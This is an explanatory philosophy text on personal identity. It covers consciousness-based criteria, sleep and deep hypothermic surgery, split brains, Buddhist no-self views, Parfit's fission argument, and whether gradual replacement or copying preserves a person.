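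Bertrand Russell proposed that neighbouring specious presents overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) explains this with three brief sounds, A, B and C, timed so that a listener can experience two but not all three together. The listener has one experience of A followed by B, and another of B followed by C. Both experiences share a single hearing of B, so the listener hears B only once, and this shared hearing links A to C.

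Dainton develops this idea using a relation he calls co-consciousness, which holds between experiences that someone has together. He thinks we cannot explain it in terms of anything simpler. In a passage that Pirates and Revolutionaries (2013) quotes, he says it extends over only a second or so and compares it to a chain in which each link passes only through its neighbours. At one second per link, a waking day of 16 hours would need more than 57,600 links, because the links overlap.

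Co-consciousness over time isn't transitive. Each experience you have had since hearing your alarm clock this morning may be co-conscious with the next, but hearing the alarm isn't co-conscious with what you are experiencing now. The phenomenal criterion therefore relies on chains of co-conscious experiences, just as Parfit's criterion relies on chains of strong connectedness.

This account does not require us to know whose experiences are involved, so it answers van Inwagen if co-consciousness exists. Simon Prosser can't tell what it would be for two of his experiences at different times to be co-conscious, unless he is simply keeping the earlier one in short-term memory. On the rival "retentional" theory, each momentary experience contains a representation of what has just happened. If Prosser is right, the flow of experience may depend on a very brief kind of memory, and the phenomenal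 criterion would be closer to the psychological one than Dainton wants.

Lee argues in *Consciousness & Continuity* that we cannot tell by introspection whether even an experience that seems perfectly smooth, such as hearing a rising pitch, is continuous or made up of discrete steps.

### The problem of sleep

Sleep presents the phenomenal criterion with a dilemma:

1. The stream of consciousness stops in dreamless sleep and under general anaesthesia.
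2. Either a person lasts only as long as her stream does, or she can last without it.
3. If she lasts only as long as her stream does, she ceases to exist on most nights, and someone else wakes up in her bed.
4. If she can last without it, something other than the stream carries her through the night, and her persistence does not consist in the stream.

Dreamless sleep may not interrupt the stream of consciousness. Indian philosophers have long debated whether someone who reports having slept peacefully is remembering an experience. But even if dreamless sleep contains some faint experience, deep anaesthesia may not.

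#### Capacities for consciousness

Most defenders of the phenomenal approach accept that something other than a continuous stream of consciousness keeps us in existence while we sleep. As evidence that we survive sleep, Duncan offers "I took a nap today and made it through." He and Dainton appeal to the capacity for consciousness, which a sleeper still has, since a loud noise would wake her. On Dainton's version, two capacities belong to the same person if they would have produced co-conscious experiences had both been active, or if a chain of such capacities links them.

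Duncan defines the capacity for consciousness by what it takes to revive a person. Shaking, cold water and cardiopulmonary resuscitation count as exercising a capacity she already has. Transplanting a frontal lobe does not, if that lobe is directly responsible for consciousness, because it changes the parts that give her the capacity.

Duncan also suggests a test for whether someone has kept the same capacity from one moment to the next. The capacity can be the same if the parts that haven't changed could still support consciousness by themselves. The ordinary turnover of molecules in the brain should pass this test because very little changes at any one moment. After a few months most of the molecules will be different, but a chain of small changes connects the old capacity to the new one.

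The appeal to capacities weakens the case for the criterion. The cello example was persuasive because you could imagine hearing the note throughout. Suppose you were under anaesthetic instead, and surgeons replaced your memories, character and body but kept the small part of your brain that makes you conscious. It is much less obvious that you would be the one to wake up. Peter Unger concludes from comparisons like this that actual consciousness distracts us when we judge such cases.

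It is also hard to say when the capacity for consciousness is gone. Some comas may involve damage that briefly leaves the brain unable to produce experience, even if someone tries to rouse the patient. Dainton and Bayne find it highly implausible that such a patient ceases to exist if she later recovers. They suggest that she survives if her brain will regain the capacity on its own under normal conditions. But this would mean that she survives if her brain repairs itself but not if a doctor has to make the same repair. Dainton has therefore considered counting a "defective" capacity, one that fairly minor alterations could restore, as enough for survival. This is more believable, but there is no obvious point at which an alteration stops being minor.

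#### Streams that bridge a gap

Johan Gustafsson thinks the stream of consciousness can continue across sleep. In his view, the last experience before sleep and the first after it can be co-conscious, meaning that the sleeper experiences them together as if there had been no gap. A person could then last for years by phenomenal continuity alone.

Gustafsson's evidence is a small number of introspective reports. These are hard to check, because someone who has just woken may have forgotten the end of a dream or be too confused to observe carefully. Even if he is right about ordinary nights, survival would depend on the link holding every time. Few people would believe that a man who woke one morning to an experience that did not join up with his last one would be a new person with the old one's brain, memories and family.

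#### Short-lived selves

Galen Strawson accepts that selves are short-lived. In *The Sense of the Self* (London Review of Books, 1996), he reports that when he sits alone thinking, his consciousness seems to keep restarting after moments of complete unconsciousness. He suggests that unbroken stretches of experience last a few seconds at most. If each lasted three seconds, a 16-hour waking day would contain 19,200 of them.

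He later called his theory the Pearl view. *The Necklace View of the Self* (2019) explains that, on this view, a person has many separate selves in succession, "like pearls on a string". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Selves*, he considered whether a self could be a lasting system in the brain, but thought such systems were not unified enough to be genuine things.

Strawson does not think that human beings die every few seconds. He had agreed to give a lecture in March, and in January he was already anxious about it, although he had no sense that his present self would be there to give it. He attributed the anxiety to an instinct for self-preservation. The instinct explains why he felt anxious, but not why the anxiety would be reasonable, and he would need some other justification for saving for old age or keeping a promise. If he justifies them by the human being who lasts,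 then that being's persistence depends on something other than the stream.

His observations are also open to dispute. Philosophy Now's *The Subject of Experience by Galen Strawson* notes that he calls experience a "gappy series" but admits that the gaps are not usually apparent. *On the temporal continuity of human consciousness* argues that he misdescribes what he finds, and that his own reports suggest the gaps are not periods of complete unconsciousness. The dilemma does not depend on these brief gaps, however, because people also sleep.

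### Brains cooled until they are silent

Surgeons who repair the aorta, the main artery from the heart, sometimes have to stop the patient's circulation. At normal body temperature this would damage the brain within minutes, so they cool the patient first. *Neurological complications post aortic arch surgery* says that each degree of cooling from 37 °C to 27 °C reduces the brain's use of oxygen by 6 to 7 per cent. If these reductions compound, a brain at 27 °C uses about half as much oxygen as it does at 37 °C.

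Cooling also reduces the electrical activity that an electroencephalogram (EEG) records through the scalp. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* gives these figures:

| Cooling | Temperature | Patients whose EEG is not yet silent | Estimated safe time without circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 14.1–20 °C | 75–88% at 20 °C | 20–30 minutes |
| Moderate | 20.1–28 °C | 99–100% at 28 °C | 10–20 minutes |
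| Mild | Above 28 °C | Not all become silent | 10 minutes |

In one study, patients had to be cooled to 12.7 °C before the EEG was silent in more than 95 per cent of them. Many people who have undergone deep cooling have therefore never had a silent EEG. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* covers 36 patients at ten hospitals, only nine of whom had usable EEG recordings. Three of the nine showed delta waves while their circulation was stopped. Delta waves are also typical of deep sleep.

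The operation is dangerous, but most patients recover well. In *Effect of moderate hypothermic circulatory arrest on neurological outcomes in elderly patients*, patients who had circulatory arrest, 77 per cent of them at 20 °C or below, had similar long-term life expectancy and quality of life to patients who had coronary surgery without circulatory arrest. *Cerebral Perfusion and Neuromonitoring during Complex Aortic Arch Surgery* reports that 2 to 8 per cent of patients have a stroke, and that scans often show new damage in people with no obvious symptoms. *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* found that problems were more likely when the EEG took a long time to become continuous again.

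Researchers usually test these patients' general mental abilities and their memory for words. *Optimization of Hypothermic Protocols for Neurocognitive Preservation in Aortic Arch Surgery* describes a trial that compared scores before surgery with scores four weeks later. Patients did no worse after moderate cooling than after deep cooling. These tests do not measure how well people remember their own lives, but surgeons would almost certainly have noticed if patients regularly woke up without knowing their families.

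The recoveries are good evidence that long-term memories do not depend on continuous electrical activity of the kind an EEG detects. The brain must store them in something that persists without that activity, such as the structure of its synapses. The recoveries don't show that all activity stopped, because electrodes on the scalp can miss activity deep in the brain or in small groups of cells.

Tests cannot show that the same person wakes up after the brain has been cooled, because a new person who began to exist when it warmed up would have the same memories and give the same answers. Most people are sure that the patient has survived, but they don't base this on the EEG.

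The operation also tests theories about capacities. No noise would wake a patient at 13 °C with no circulation, and she would die without intervention. Her brain will not regain consciousness by itself, so she fails the condition that Dainton and Bayne proposed for comas. Duncan could say that warming her and restarting her circulation exercise a capacity she still has, since they leave her brain's structure unchanged. Dainton could say that her capacity is defective but easily restored. Both answers depend on her brain's structure having survived the cold, which makes their theories hard to distinguish from the brain criterion.

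### One stream or two?

Sleep interrupts a person's stream of consciousness, and surgery for severe epilepsy may divide it. To stop seizures from spreading, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain* (Lövgren, 2025) describes experiments since the 1960s in which patients' hemispheres could not pass information to each other.

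In a typical split-brain experiment, the patient looks at a dot while a picture of a key appears briefly to its left. Signals from that side go to the right hemisphere, but in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. The patient says she saw nothing, yet her left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, can pick out a key by touch from a set of hidden objects. In everyday life, patients usually behave as if nothing were divided, partly because they can move their eyes and so show everything to both hemispheres.

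Roger Sperry, who led the early research, concluded that each hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness. Bayne disagrees, holding in *Motivating the Unity Thesis* that all the experiences a subject has at one time are parts of a single total experience. To reconcile this with the experiments, he has suggested that a split-brain patient has one stream, which switches rapidly between hemispheres. Others think the patient's consciousness is partly unified. A feeling of hunger might be co-conscious with what each hemisphere sees, though the two sights are not co-conscious with each other. This is hard to imagine, and it would mean that co-consciousness is not transitive even at a single moment.

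In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients and found that the division was less complete than described in textbooks. The patients could report the presence and location of an object on either side of their field of view, in words or with either hand. But they could not tell whether two objects on opposite sides were the same. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the patients had divided perception but undivided consciousness.

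Lukas Volz, Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues replied that one hemisphere might be picking up cues from the other. If the right hemisphere sees something on the left and moves the eyes slightly towards it, the left hemisphere can detect the movement and say where the object was. Each hemisphere also has some control over the hand on its own side. In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues reported almost normal communication between the hemispheres in a patient who had kept about a centimetre of the corpus callosum. Results may therefore depend on which fibres the surgeon cut.

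None of these experiments directly measures how many streams of consciousness a patient has. If a hand and a voice give the same answer, they may express one experience or two matching ones. The number matters a great deal for the phenomenal criterion, because two separate streams would suggest two people in one skull, even though the patient's family sees only one.

### Experiences without an owner

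David Hume thought there was no self apart from experiences. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he reported that whenever he looked for himself, he found only some particular perception, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. He concluded that a person is a bundle of perceptions linked by resemblance and causation. He accepted that during sound sleep, when he had no perceptions, he could truly be said not to exist.

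Madden remarks that we don't think of experiences as free-floating, because an experience seems to need someone to have it. *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness* explains that philosophers such as Hume and James were trying to rebuild the subject of experience from experiences, more than to get rid of it. For James, the continuing identity of a consciousness is a name for the practical fact that new experiences look back on old ones, find them "warm" and treat them as their own.

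Hume's links of resemblance and causation do not clearly separate one bundle from another. If I tell you about my toothache, my thought causes a similar thought in you, but our minds do not become one. Hume later admitted he was dissatisfied with his account. Dainton can handle this case better, since my toothache is co-conscious with the sound of my own voice and not with anything you feel. But co-consciousness does not connect experiences separated by a night's sleep, so Dainton has to rely on capacities for experience there. On his view, a person can exist all night without having any experiences, whereas Hume's bundle cannot exist without them.

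Buddhist philosophers described a person as a causal series without an owner many centuries before Hume. In the *Questions of King Milinda*, the king asks the monk Nāgasena whether someone who is reborn is the same person or another. Nāgasena asks whether the king is the same now as when he was a baby. When the king says he is not, Nāgasena points out that he would then have had no mother or teacher. He compares a person to a lamp that burns all night. The flame in the last watch of the night is not the same as the flame in the first, but it is the same lamp throughout. In the same way, he says, one state arises as another passes away, and the person is "neither the same nor another".

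The links in this series are causal, so unlike on Dainton's view, earlier and later states need not feel joined. In the Buddhist view, the series also continues after death. Theravada philosophers answered the problem of sleep by holding that a succession of passive mental states, called *bhavaṅga*, continues when there is no dreaming or active thought. These states serve the same purpose as Dainton's capacities, but they are mental events that keep occurring, whereas a capacity can last without anything happening in the mind.

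Dainton's theory needs no separate owner either, since it holds that a person consists of capacities for consciousness. But he would say that the adult king is the person who was once a baby, as long as the right chain of capacities connects them. Nāgasena would accept the chain but still would not call the baby and the king the same. Oil supplies Nāgasena's flame with new matter all night, much as sap supplies Locke's oak, but Locke concluded that the oak remained the same oak.

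## Division of a person and what matters in survival

If a person persists through continuity of mind, brain or consciousness, that continuity might divide, and she would then have two successors with equally good claims to be her. Philosophers call this fission.

Parfit's version of the best-known case develops David Wiggins's idea of a person dividing like an amoeba. Suppose Tom is one of identical triplets. An accident has fatally injured Tom's body and his two brothers' brains. Surgeons divide Tom's brain and put one half into each brother's body. Two people, Lefty and Righty, wake up. Each believes he is Tom, seems to remember Tom's life and has Tom's character.

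The story assumes that either half of Tom's brain can do everything the whole brain did, and that surgeons can divide even the lower brain. Parfit thinks surgeons will probably never be able to do this, but he calls the obstacle merely technical. He would have been more troubled if one stream of consciousness could not become two, but he thought split-brain patients showed that this had already happened. Later experiments have made that less certain. People who live with one hemisphere after a hemispherectomy are better evidence for the story's most important assumption, that half a brain can be enough.

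If only one half of Tom's brain had survived the operation, most people who think that we go with our brains would say that the recipient was Tom. But the same reasoning applies to both halves:

1. Tom is Lefty.
2. Tom is Righty.
3. Lefty is not Righty.

Since identity is transitive, the first two statements imply that Lefty is Righty, which contradicts the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches the same contradiction by counting. If Tom is both men, there is only one person in the story, but if Lefty is not Righty, there are at least two.

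Perhaps Lefty and Righty are one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit takes this possibility seriously because of another imaginary case, in which he can disconnect his hemispheres by raising an eyebrow. In a physics exam, he divides his mind for ten minutes, works on a different calculation in each half, then reunites it and remembers doing both. It would be strange to say that two people who existed for only ten minutes did the work. But if Lefty and Righty lived on different continents for years, forgot each other's faces and then happened to play each other at a tennis club, few people would believe that both players were Tom.

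### Two men who remember being Guy Fawkes

The modern debate began with a paper by Bernard Williams about Charlie, a man who wakes up with apparent memories of Guy Fawkes's life. Williams pointed out that the same thing could happen to Charlie's brother Robert. They can't both be Fawkes, and nothing favours one over the other, so neither is. Williams concluded that Charlie would not be Fawkes even if he were the only claimant, because Robert's memories make no difference to how Charlie is related to Fawkes. Thomas Reid had made a similar objection to Locke, that if consciousness could pass from one being to another, twenty beings might be the same person.

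Parfit finds two requirements behind Williams's argument:

- Whether a future person is me must depend only on the relation between us, and not on what happens to anyone else.
- Because identity matters so much, it can't depend on a trivial fact.

Williams thought the argument counted against psychological criteria and in favour of bodily ones. But brains can also be divided, at least in imagination, and amoebas actually do divide their whole bodies. Parfit argues that no plausible criterion of identity can meet both requirements.

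### What could have happened to Tom

The most common answer is that Tom has ceased to exist. Psychological theorists add a non-branching rule to their criterion, so that a future person is Tom only if nobody else is psychologically continuous with Tom at the same time. The rule removes the contradiction, but it means that Tom survives if one half of his brain is destroyed and the other is transplanted, and dies if both halves are transplanted successfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that transplanting one hemisphere and leaving the other in place would also be fatal. The rule also violates Williams's first requirement, because whether Lefty is Tom depends on whether Righty's operation succeeds.

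Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), is less strict. A later person is Tom if he continues Tom closely enough, and more closely than anyone else does. Nozick illustrates it with an imaginary history of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. Three members keep meeting in Istanbul and believe the others are dead, so they consider themselves the Circle. They then learn that nine members have been meeting in America. Nozick says the larger group is the Circle and the Istanbul group is only an offshoot.

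If Righty inherited more of Tom's memories and character than Lefty did, Nozick's theory implies that Righty is Tom. If the halves are exactly alike, Tom has no closest continuer and has ceased to exist, as the non-branching rule also implies. The theory also violates Williams's first requirement. If Righty dies on the operating table, the less complete Lefty may be Tom, so events in the next room determine whether the man in Lefty's bed has lived for forty years or for a few minutes. This dependence seems harmless for a discussion group but is harder to accept for a person, especially for anyone who thinks that identity is what matters.

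David Lewis held that nobody dies when Tom is divided into Lefty and Righty, because there were two people all along. On the theory of temporal parts, Lefty and Righty share every stage of life before the operation and have separate stages after it, like two roads that share a stretch before they fork. "Tom" was a name for both of them. Neither could have noticed the other before the operation, since they had the same body and the same thoughts.

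On this view, the number of people in a room today can depend on an operation next year. Lewis softened this by saying that we ordinarily count people as one if they share their present stage. Predictions are still a problem, because if Tom says "I will live in Paris" and only Lefty moves there, the statement is true of one speaker and false of the other.

Lewis wanted to show that we need not choose between identity and psychological continuity as what matters in survival, because two stages belong to the same person exactly when the right mental relation links them. Parfit replied that the choice can still make a difference. Suppose Lefty dies soon after the operation and Righty lives for decades. Before the operation, Lefty and Righty share their present stage, so that stage has the right mental relation to everything in Righty's long future. Lefty therefore has decades to look forward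 to if that relation is what matters, but only days if identity is.

Lewis answered that the shared stage can't want Lefty in particular to survive, because its thoughts belong equally to both men. It can want only that at least one of them survives, and Righty's survival satisfies that wish. The answer is consistent, but it means that Lefty can get what he wanted from survival even when he is dead, which is close to what Parfit believes.

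Someone who thinks identity is a further fact, over and above physical and psychological continuity, can say that Tom is just one of the two men. Roderick Chisholm, as Parfit quotes him, thought that "Will I be Lefty?" must have a definite answer even if all our usual criteria break down. But nobody could discover the answer. If Tom woke up as Lefty, he would be sure that he had survived, but Righty would be equally sure on the same evidence, so Lefty would have no good reason to trust his own conviction. If Tom has a soul, there is also no reason why it would go to one body instead of the other, though Parfit allows that it might go to one at random. This doesn't prove that there is no further fact, but it would be odd if even Tom could not detect the fact that mattered most to him.

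Parfit answers that these are different descriptions of one outcome, not different possible outcomes. In that outcome, two people each have half of Tom's brain and are psychologically continuous with him. Similarly, when the French Socialist Party split in 1881, someone who knew what all its members did afterwards could know everything that had happened without deciding whether the old party still existed. Parfit thinks the best description is that neither man is Tom. But he thinks Tom should instead ask whether to regard the operation as like death or like survival.

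### The argument that identity is not what matters

Parfit compares Tom's case with one in which surgeons destroy half of the brain and transplant the other half. The argument has three premises:

1. If only one transplant takes place and it succeeds, Tom's relation to the recipient contains what matters in survival.
2. A second successful transplant can't take away what matters, because it leaves Tom's relation to the first recipient as it was.
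3. When both transplants succeed, neither recipient is Tom.
4. So Tom can have what matters without being identical to anyone in the future, and identity is not what matters.

#### Does a single transplant preserve what matters?

Most animalists deny that Tom would survive even a single transplant, because half a brain is not an organism. They still have to say whether his relation to the recipient contains what matters in survival. If it does, then what matters can be present without identity, even with only one recipient. If it doesn't, Tom should think the operation no better than dying, which is hard to believe.

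Those who believe that identity is a further fact, beyond physical and psychological continuity, have a stronger objection. Richard Swinburne holds that these continuities have no value in themselves. If he is right, a single transplant preserves what matters only if Tom himself survives it, and the recipient's having Tom's memories doesn't guarantee that he does.

In *Self and Identity*, Merricks (2022) develops a view of this kind by separating the question of what it is to have what matters in survival from the question of why someone has it. A future person's having what matters in survival for Tom consists in its being appropriate for Tom to anticipate that person's experiences as his own and to have self-interested concern about them. This is appropriate because that person is Tom. Merricks therefore agrees that identity is not what matters in survival, but thinks that it explains why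 a future person has what matters. According to the review of *Self and Identity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book defends identity as both sufficient and necessary for having what matters. The argument that it is sufficient depends on rejecting the theory of temporal parts.

On this view, if neither Lefty nor Righty is Tom, Tom shouldn't anticipate the experiences of either. Merricks also doesn't have to accept that Tom's relation to Lefty is the same whether or not the second transplant succeeds. If identity does not consist in continuity, and Lefty is Tom in one case but not in the other, the relations differ in the respect that matters.

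Parfit concedes that people who believe in souls could plausibly say that identity is what matters. But he thinks that without souls, or something like them, a further fact would have nothing to consist in. Merricks, an anticriterialist, would deny that identity has to consist in anything. The fission argument can't settle that disagreement, so it is persuasive mainly to those who already believe that identity consists in continuity.

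#### Can a second success be a loss?

Someone might accept that identity consists in continuity and still say that uniqueness matters. Parfit puts the objection as a formula:

PI = R + U

Here PI is personal identity, R is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, and U is the fact that R holds between one person now and only one person in the future. If identity includes something that R lacks, perhaps identity is what matters after all. A philosopher who agrees with Ernest Sosa that identity is important could add that a thing's value often depends on what else exists. For example, the only key to a safe is worth more to its owner than the same key would be if someone else had a copy.

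Parfit accepts that uniqueness can make some difference. Lefty and Righty would both want to finish Tom's book and to live with the woman he loves. If Tom had always wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher, though, each of them could take up one career and be glad of the other's success. But Parfit argues that the relation itself must matter most. Someone who thought division as bad as death would be like someone who refused a drug that doubled his years of life because he regarded taking it as dying. The only difference is that with division the extra years run at the same time.

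As an analogy, he also imagines a community where every birth produces twins. A child who loses its twin suffers psychological harm, so parents believe that every child needs a twin. One year, some mothers have triplets. Strictly speaking, these children have no twins, but their parents need not worry, because what mattered was having at least one sibling.

The second key makes the first less valuable for a practical reason: someone else can now open the safe. Lefty's and Righty's rivalry over the book and the woman is a similar practical problem, and it doesn't seem as bad as death. Anyone who rejects the premise has to explain why having a single successor matters in itself. Munoz Corcuera (2024), in *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario*, thinks that defenders of the importance of identity should deny that what matters may be present in fission, and argues that the fission argument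 fails for anyone who shares one of Parfit's own ontological commitments. One possible reason for the denial is that people value the particular course of their lives, including ties to others that two successors can't both continue. But a divorce or a long exile can also end those ties, and people don't usually regard either as death.

#### Is identity lost?

Lewis would reject the third premise because on his view both men survive, and Chisholm would reject it because one of them may be Tom. Each can avoid the conclusion only by accepting the problems with his own account of fission. Even that may not be enough for Lewis, because another man's survival can satisfy the wish that Lewis allows the shared stage to have.

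#### From one case to every case

Mark Johnston has argued that even if Tom should care about Lefty and Righty as he would about himself, this shows only that identity is not always what matters. In ordinary life there is only one candidate for being the same person, and it may still be reasonable to care about a future person because that person is oneself. Tom would then be extending this concern to a strange case that his normal attitudes do not cover.

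This seriously limits the argument, because a rule can be sound and still have exceptions. Parfit can answer that his argument also explains the exception. If the relation to one successor is enough to justify Tom's concern in fission, the same relation is present whenever an ordinary person wakes up, and identity adds nothing further.

### An argument without division

Parfit's second argument doesn't require two successors. He argues that if personal identity just consists in certain other facts, identity can't matter in itself, because only those facts can. Johnston calls this an Argument from Below.

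Suppose a man is partly paralysed, and his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons can put the paralysed man's head on his twin's healthy body. On the bodily criterion, the man who wakes up is the twin, with false beliefs about who he is. Parfit thinks the paralysed man should agree to the operation anyway. The claim that he would not survive it amounts only to the fact that his head would be attached to a different body. If that doesn't matter in itself, he has no reason to be troubled when someone calls the operation his death.

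He compares two questions about pain. A patient who asks a doctor whether the treatment will be painful wants to know what will happen. A traveller who knows she will be seasick on a Channel crossing and asks whether seasickness counts as pain is asking only about a word. He thinks that once we know all the facts about bodies and minds, "Will that person be me?" is like the traveller's question.

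Johnston replies with an Argument from Above, in which the smaller facts matter because of what they add up to. He also objects that, if everything consists of particles, Parfit's reasoning would show that nothing matters, because no fact about particles matters in itself. Parfit answers that his argument applies only where someone who knew the smaller facts and understood the relevant concept could work out the larger fact. Someone who knew how every particle in a woman's body moves, and what our words mean, could not work out everything important about her from that knowledge alone.

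This reply answers the objection about particles but not Johnston's Argument from Above. A friendship may consist in many conversations, favours and shared jokes, none of which matters much by itself. Parfit could say that they matter together, but then Johnston can say the same about the facts that make up a person's survival.

### What would change if Parfit were right

Parfit uses the name "Reductionism" for the view that our existence involves only a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events. He distinguishes two claims about what would follow if it were true:

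- **The Extreme Claim:** we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures.
- **The Moderate Claim:** psychological connectedness and continuity give us a reason to be specially concerned about our own futures.

Swinburne accepts the conditional behind the Extreme Claim, but not Reductionism. John Perry, a Reductionist, comes close to accepting the Extreme Claim. He holds that I have no more reason to prevent my own future pain than a stranger's, unless the pain would interfere with my present projects. Parfit finds both claims defensible and knows of no argument that refutes either. The fission argument can't decide between them, because its conclusion is only that division is about as good as ordinary survival. An extremist can agree and add that neither gives Tom any reason for special concern.

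**Fear of death.** Parfit writes that when he believed in a further fact, his life seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. After he changed his mind, the walls disappeared and other people seemed closer. Instead of thinking "I shall be dead", he could think that no future experiences would be connected in certain ways to his present ones, which he found less depressing. He says that the same change of mind may affect others differently.

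**Anticipation of pain.** A father may be more distressed by his child's coming pain than by his own, but he can't fearfully anticipate feeling it. Parfit thinks that perhaps only a further fact could justify such anticipation, even of one's own pain. He would still have been greatly distressed to learn that he would soon be in agony. He could suppress this concern for a while by going over his arguments, but it soon returned. Evolution would have produced this concern whether or not it was justified, so the fact that everybody has it isn't evidence that it is justified.

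**Prudence.** The usual view is that a rational person cares equally about every part of her future. If psychological connectedness is part of what matters, she may care less about her old age. Parfit concludes that we ought to stop people, such as a teenager who takes up smoking, from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others, rather than excuse them. Merricks, by contrast, holds that survival does not come in degrees because identity does not.

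**Responsibility.** Here the Extreme Claim is that nobody deserves punishment for a past crime. Parfit again thinks one could defend or deny this, but finds it more plausible that weaker connections to a person's past self reduce the punishment he deserves, much as a minor accomplice deserves less than the main offender. A man of ninety who has deservedly won the Nobel Peace Prize may no longer deserve punishment if he confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Other reasons for detaining criminals, such as deterrence and protecting the public, don't depend on how closely they are connected to their past.

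Division gives some support to the view that desert does not require identity. If only the person who committed a crime could deserve punishment for it, and division ended that person's existence, a murderer could escape justice by dividing. But most people would probably think both of his successors bore some responsibility for the murder.

**Promises.** Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. He signs a document committing himself to this, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he changes his mind. In middle age he does, and tells her he releases her from the promise. She may feel that only the young man she married could release her. Talk of earlier and later "selves" expresses her loyalty well, but Parfit warns against taking it literally.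 He compares it to the way historians divide one country's past into several nations.

### Buddhist monastics and the fear of death

Parfit described only his own consolation, but Tibetan Buddhism teaches a similar view to whole communities as a remedy for the fear of death. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) compared Tibetan monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. The researchers expected the monastics to fear death least.

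In the part of the study about the self, 520 people, 60 of them monastics, rated how strongly they agreed that they had a core self that stays the same. A larger sample of 1,585, including 300 monastics, rated statements such as that dying in a year frightened them because of "the loss and destruction of the self". Finally, 1,181 people, 240 of them monastics, imagined having a fatal disease and a single dose of medicine. They could take it and live six more months, or give it to a stranger, who might gain anything from a month to more than five years.

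| Group | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would keep the medicine in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (non-religious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (non-religious) |

The monastics denied the self most firmly, but they feared its destruction far more than anyone else and were the least willing to give up the medicine. Yet 95 per cent of them said they coped with the prospect of death by reflecting that no self stays the same anyway. When the researchers asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist would answer, the average fear score was only 2.23.

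The monastics believed in an afterlife as firmly as the other religious groups, so weak belief in one doesn't explain the result. Their fear was also specific, since they were no more afraid of death than most of the other groups on the full scale, which covers other worries such as the effect on one's family.

Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics accept the doctrine but still feel that they are the people whose lives they remember. Teaching may have removed their belief in a self that passes from one life to the next without weakening this feeling within a single life. Death would then threaten the only self they have any real conviction about. Buddhist philosophers similarly say that argument can remove a belief in the self learned from doctrine, but that only long meditation can remove the innate sense of being a self. None of the participants were long-term meditators.

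Every one of the monastics answered zero when asked how much their personality, values and goals would stay the same over five years. This supports the idea that they were partly reciting doctrine, since it is hard to believe that they all expected to keep none of their present character.

The study is good evidence that sincerely denying a lasting self is not enough to remove the fear of losing it. It can't show that the denial caused the fear, because the researchers compared existing groups and did not change anyone's beliefs. Monastics differ from other people in many ways, and some may have kept the medicine because they thought a monk's life would do more good than a stranger's. The study covered only one Buddhist tradition, and it leaves open whether years of meditation would remove the fear where teaching did not.

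The results also do not count against Parfit's claim about what we have reason to care about, since a fear can persist after someone has seen that it is groundless. Parfit expected this of himself, and compared his remaining doubts to the fear he felt at the window of a skyscraper when he knew he was in no danger.

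## Whether gradual replacement and copying preserve a person

Lefty and Righty each have half of Tom's original brain. A copy of Tom built from other atoms would have none of it, but some people who know how fast the body replaces its atoms conclude that the copy would be Tom. They reason that Tom was always the way his atoms were organised, not the atoms themselves.

### From new atoms to a pattern

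The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that "We are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves." He compared people to whirlpools in a river and saw nothing absurd in principle about sending someone by telegraph. In a 1955 lecture, *The Value of Science*, the physicist Richard Feynman described a finding that a rat's brain replaces half of its phosphorus in two weeks. He said of his own brain that "there are always new atoms, but always doing the same dance".

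Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, went further in *Mind Children* (1988): "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described himself as "rather like the pattern that water makes in a stream". Mind Matters (2025) calls him a patternist, someone who thinks that mental patterns make up a person's identity. But in his book, Kurzweil denied that a copy made while he slept would be him, and said he would object if someone then offered to dispose of his old body.

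The full argument from turnover to copying runs as follows:

1. My body keeps exchanging its atoms, so I don't need any particular atoms to persist.
2. Any atoms of the right kinds will therefore do, as long as they have the same arrangement.
3. It makes no difference how they come to have that arrangement.
4. So an exact copy of me would be me.

Turnover is good evidence that I don't need particular atoms to survive, but it is no evidence that having the same arrangement is enough, because the new atoms always join a body that already exists. A body's arrangement also changes over time. The woman with the class photograph has a larger brain than the child in it had, and different memories, so if survival required keeping the same arrangement, she would not be that child.

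A defender of the pattern view can say that the pattern may change as long as each version develops from the one before. This view is much better, but it makes a person's history matter, and a copy has an unusual history. The argument that a person survives copying then depends entirely on the claim that it doesn't matter how the pattern is produced. Metabolism can't support that claim, because it only ever preserves the pattern by replacing matter gradually.

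The word "pattern" makes this gap easy to miss because it can refer to either a type or a token. Philosophers distinguish a type, such as a dance that many companies can perform, from its tokens, the particular performances. In Feynman's image, the atoms are dancers who are replaced during a single performance. If a second company performs the same steps in another theatre, there are two performances of one dance. Similarly, a whirlpool lasts while water flows through it, but a whirlpool of the same shape in another river is a second whirlpool.

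### What metabolism preserves

A body that exchanges its atoms has several features that a copy may lack. It keeps working during the exchange, and its existing parts take in each new one. It has an unbroken history in which earlier states help cause later ones. It also normally has only one successor.

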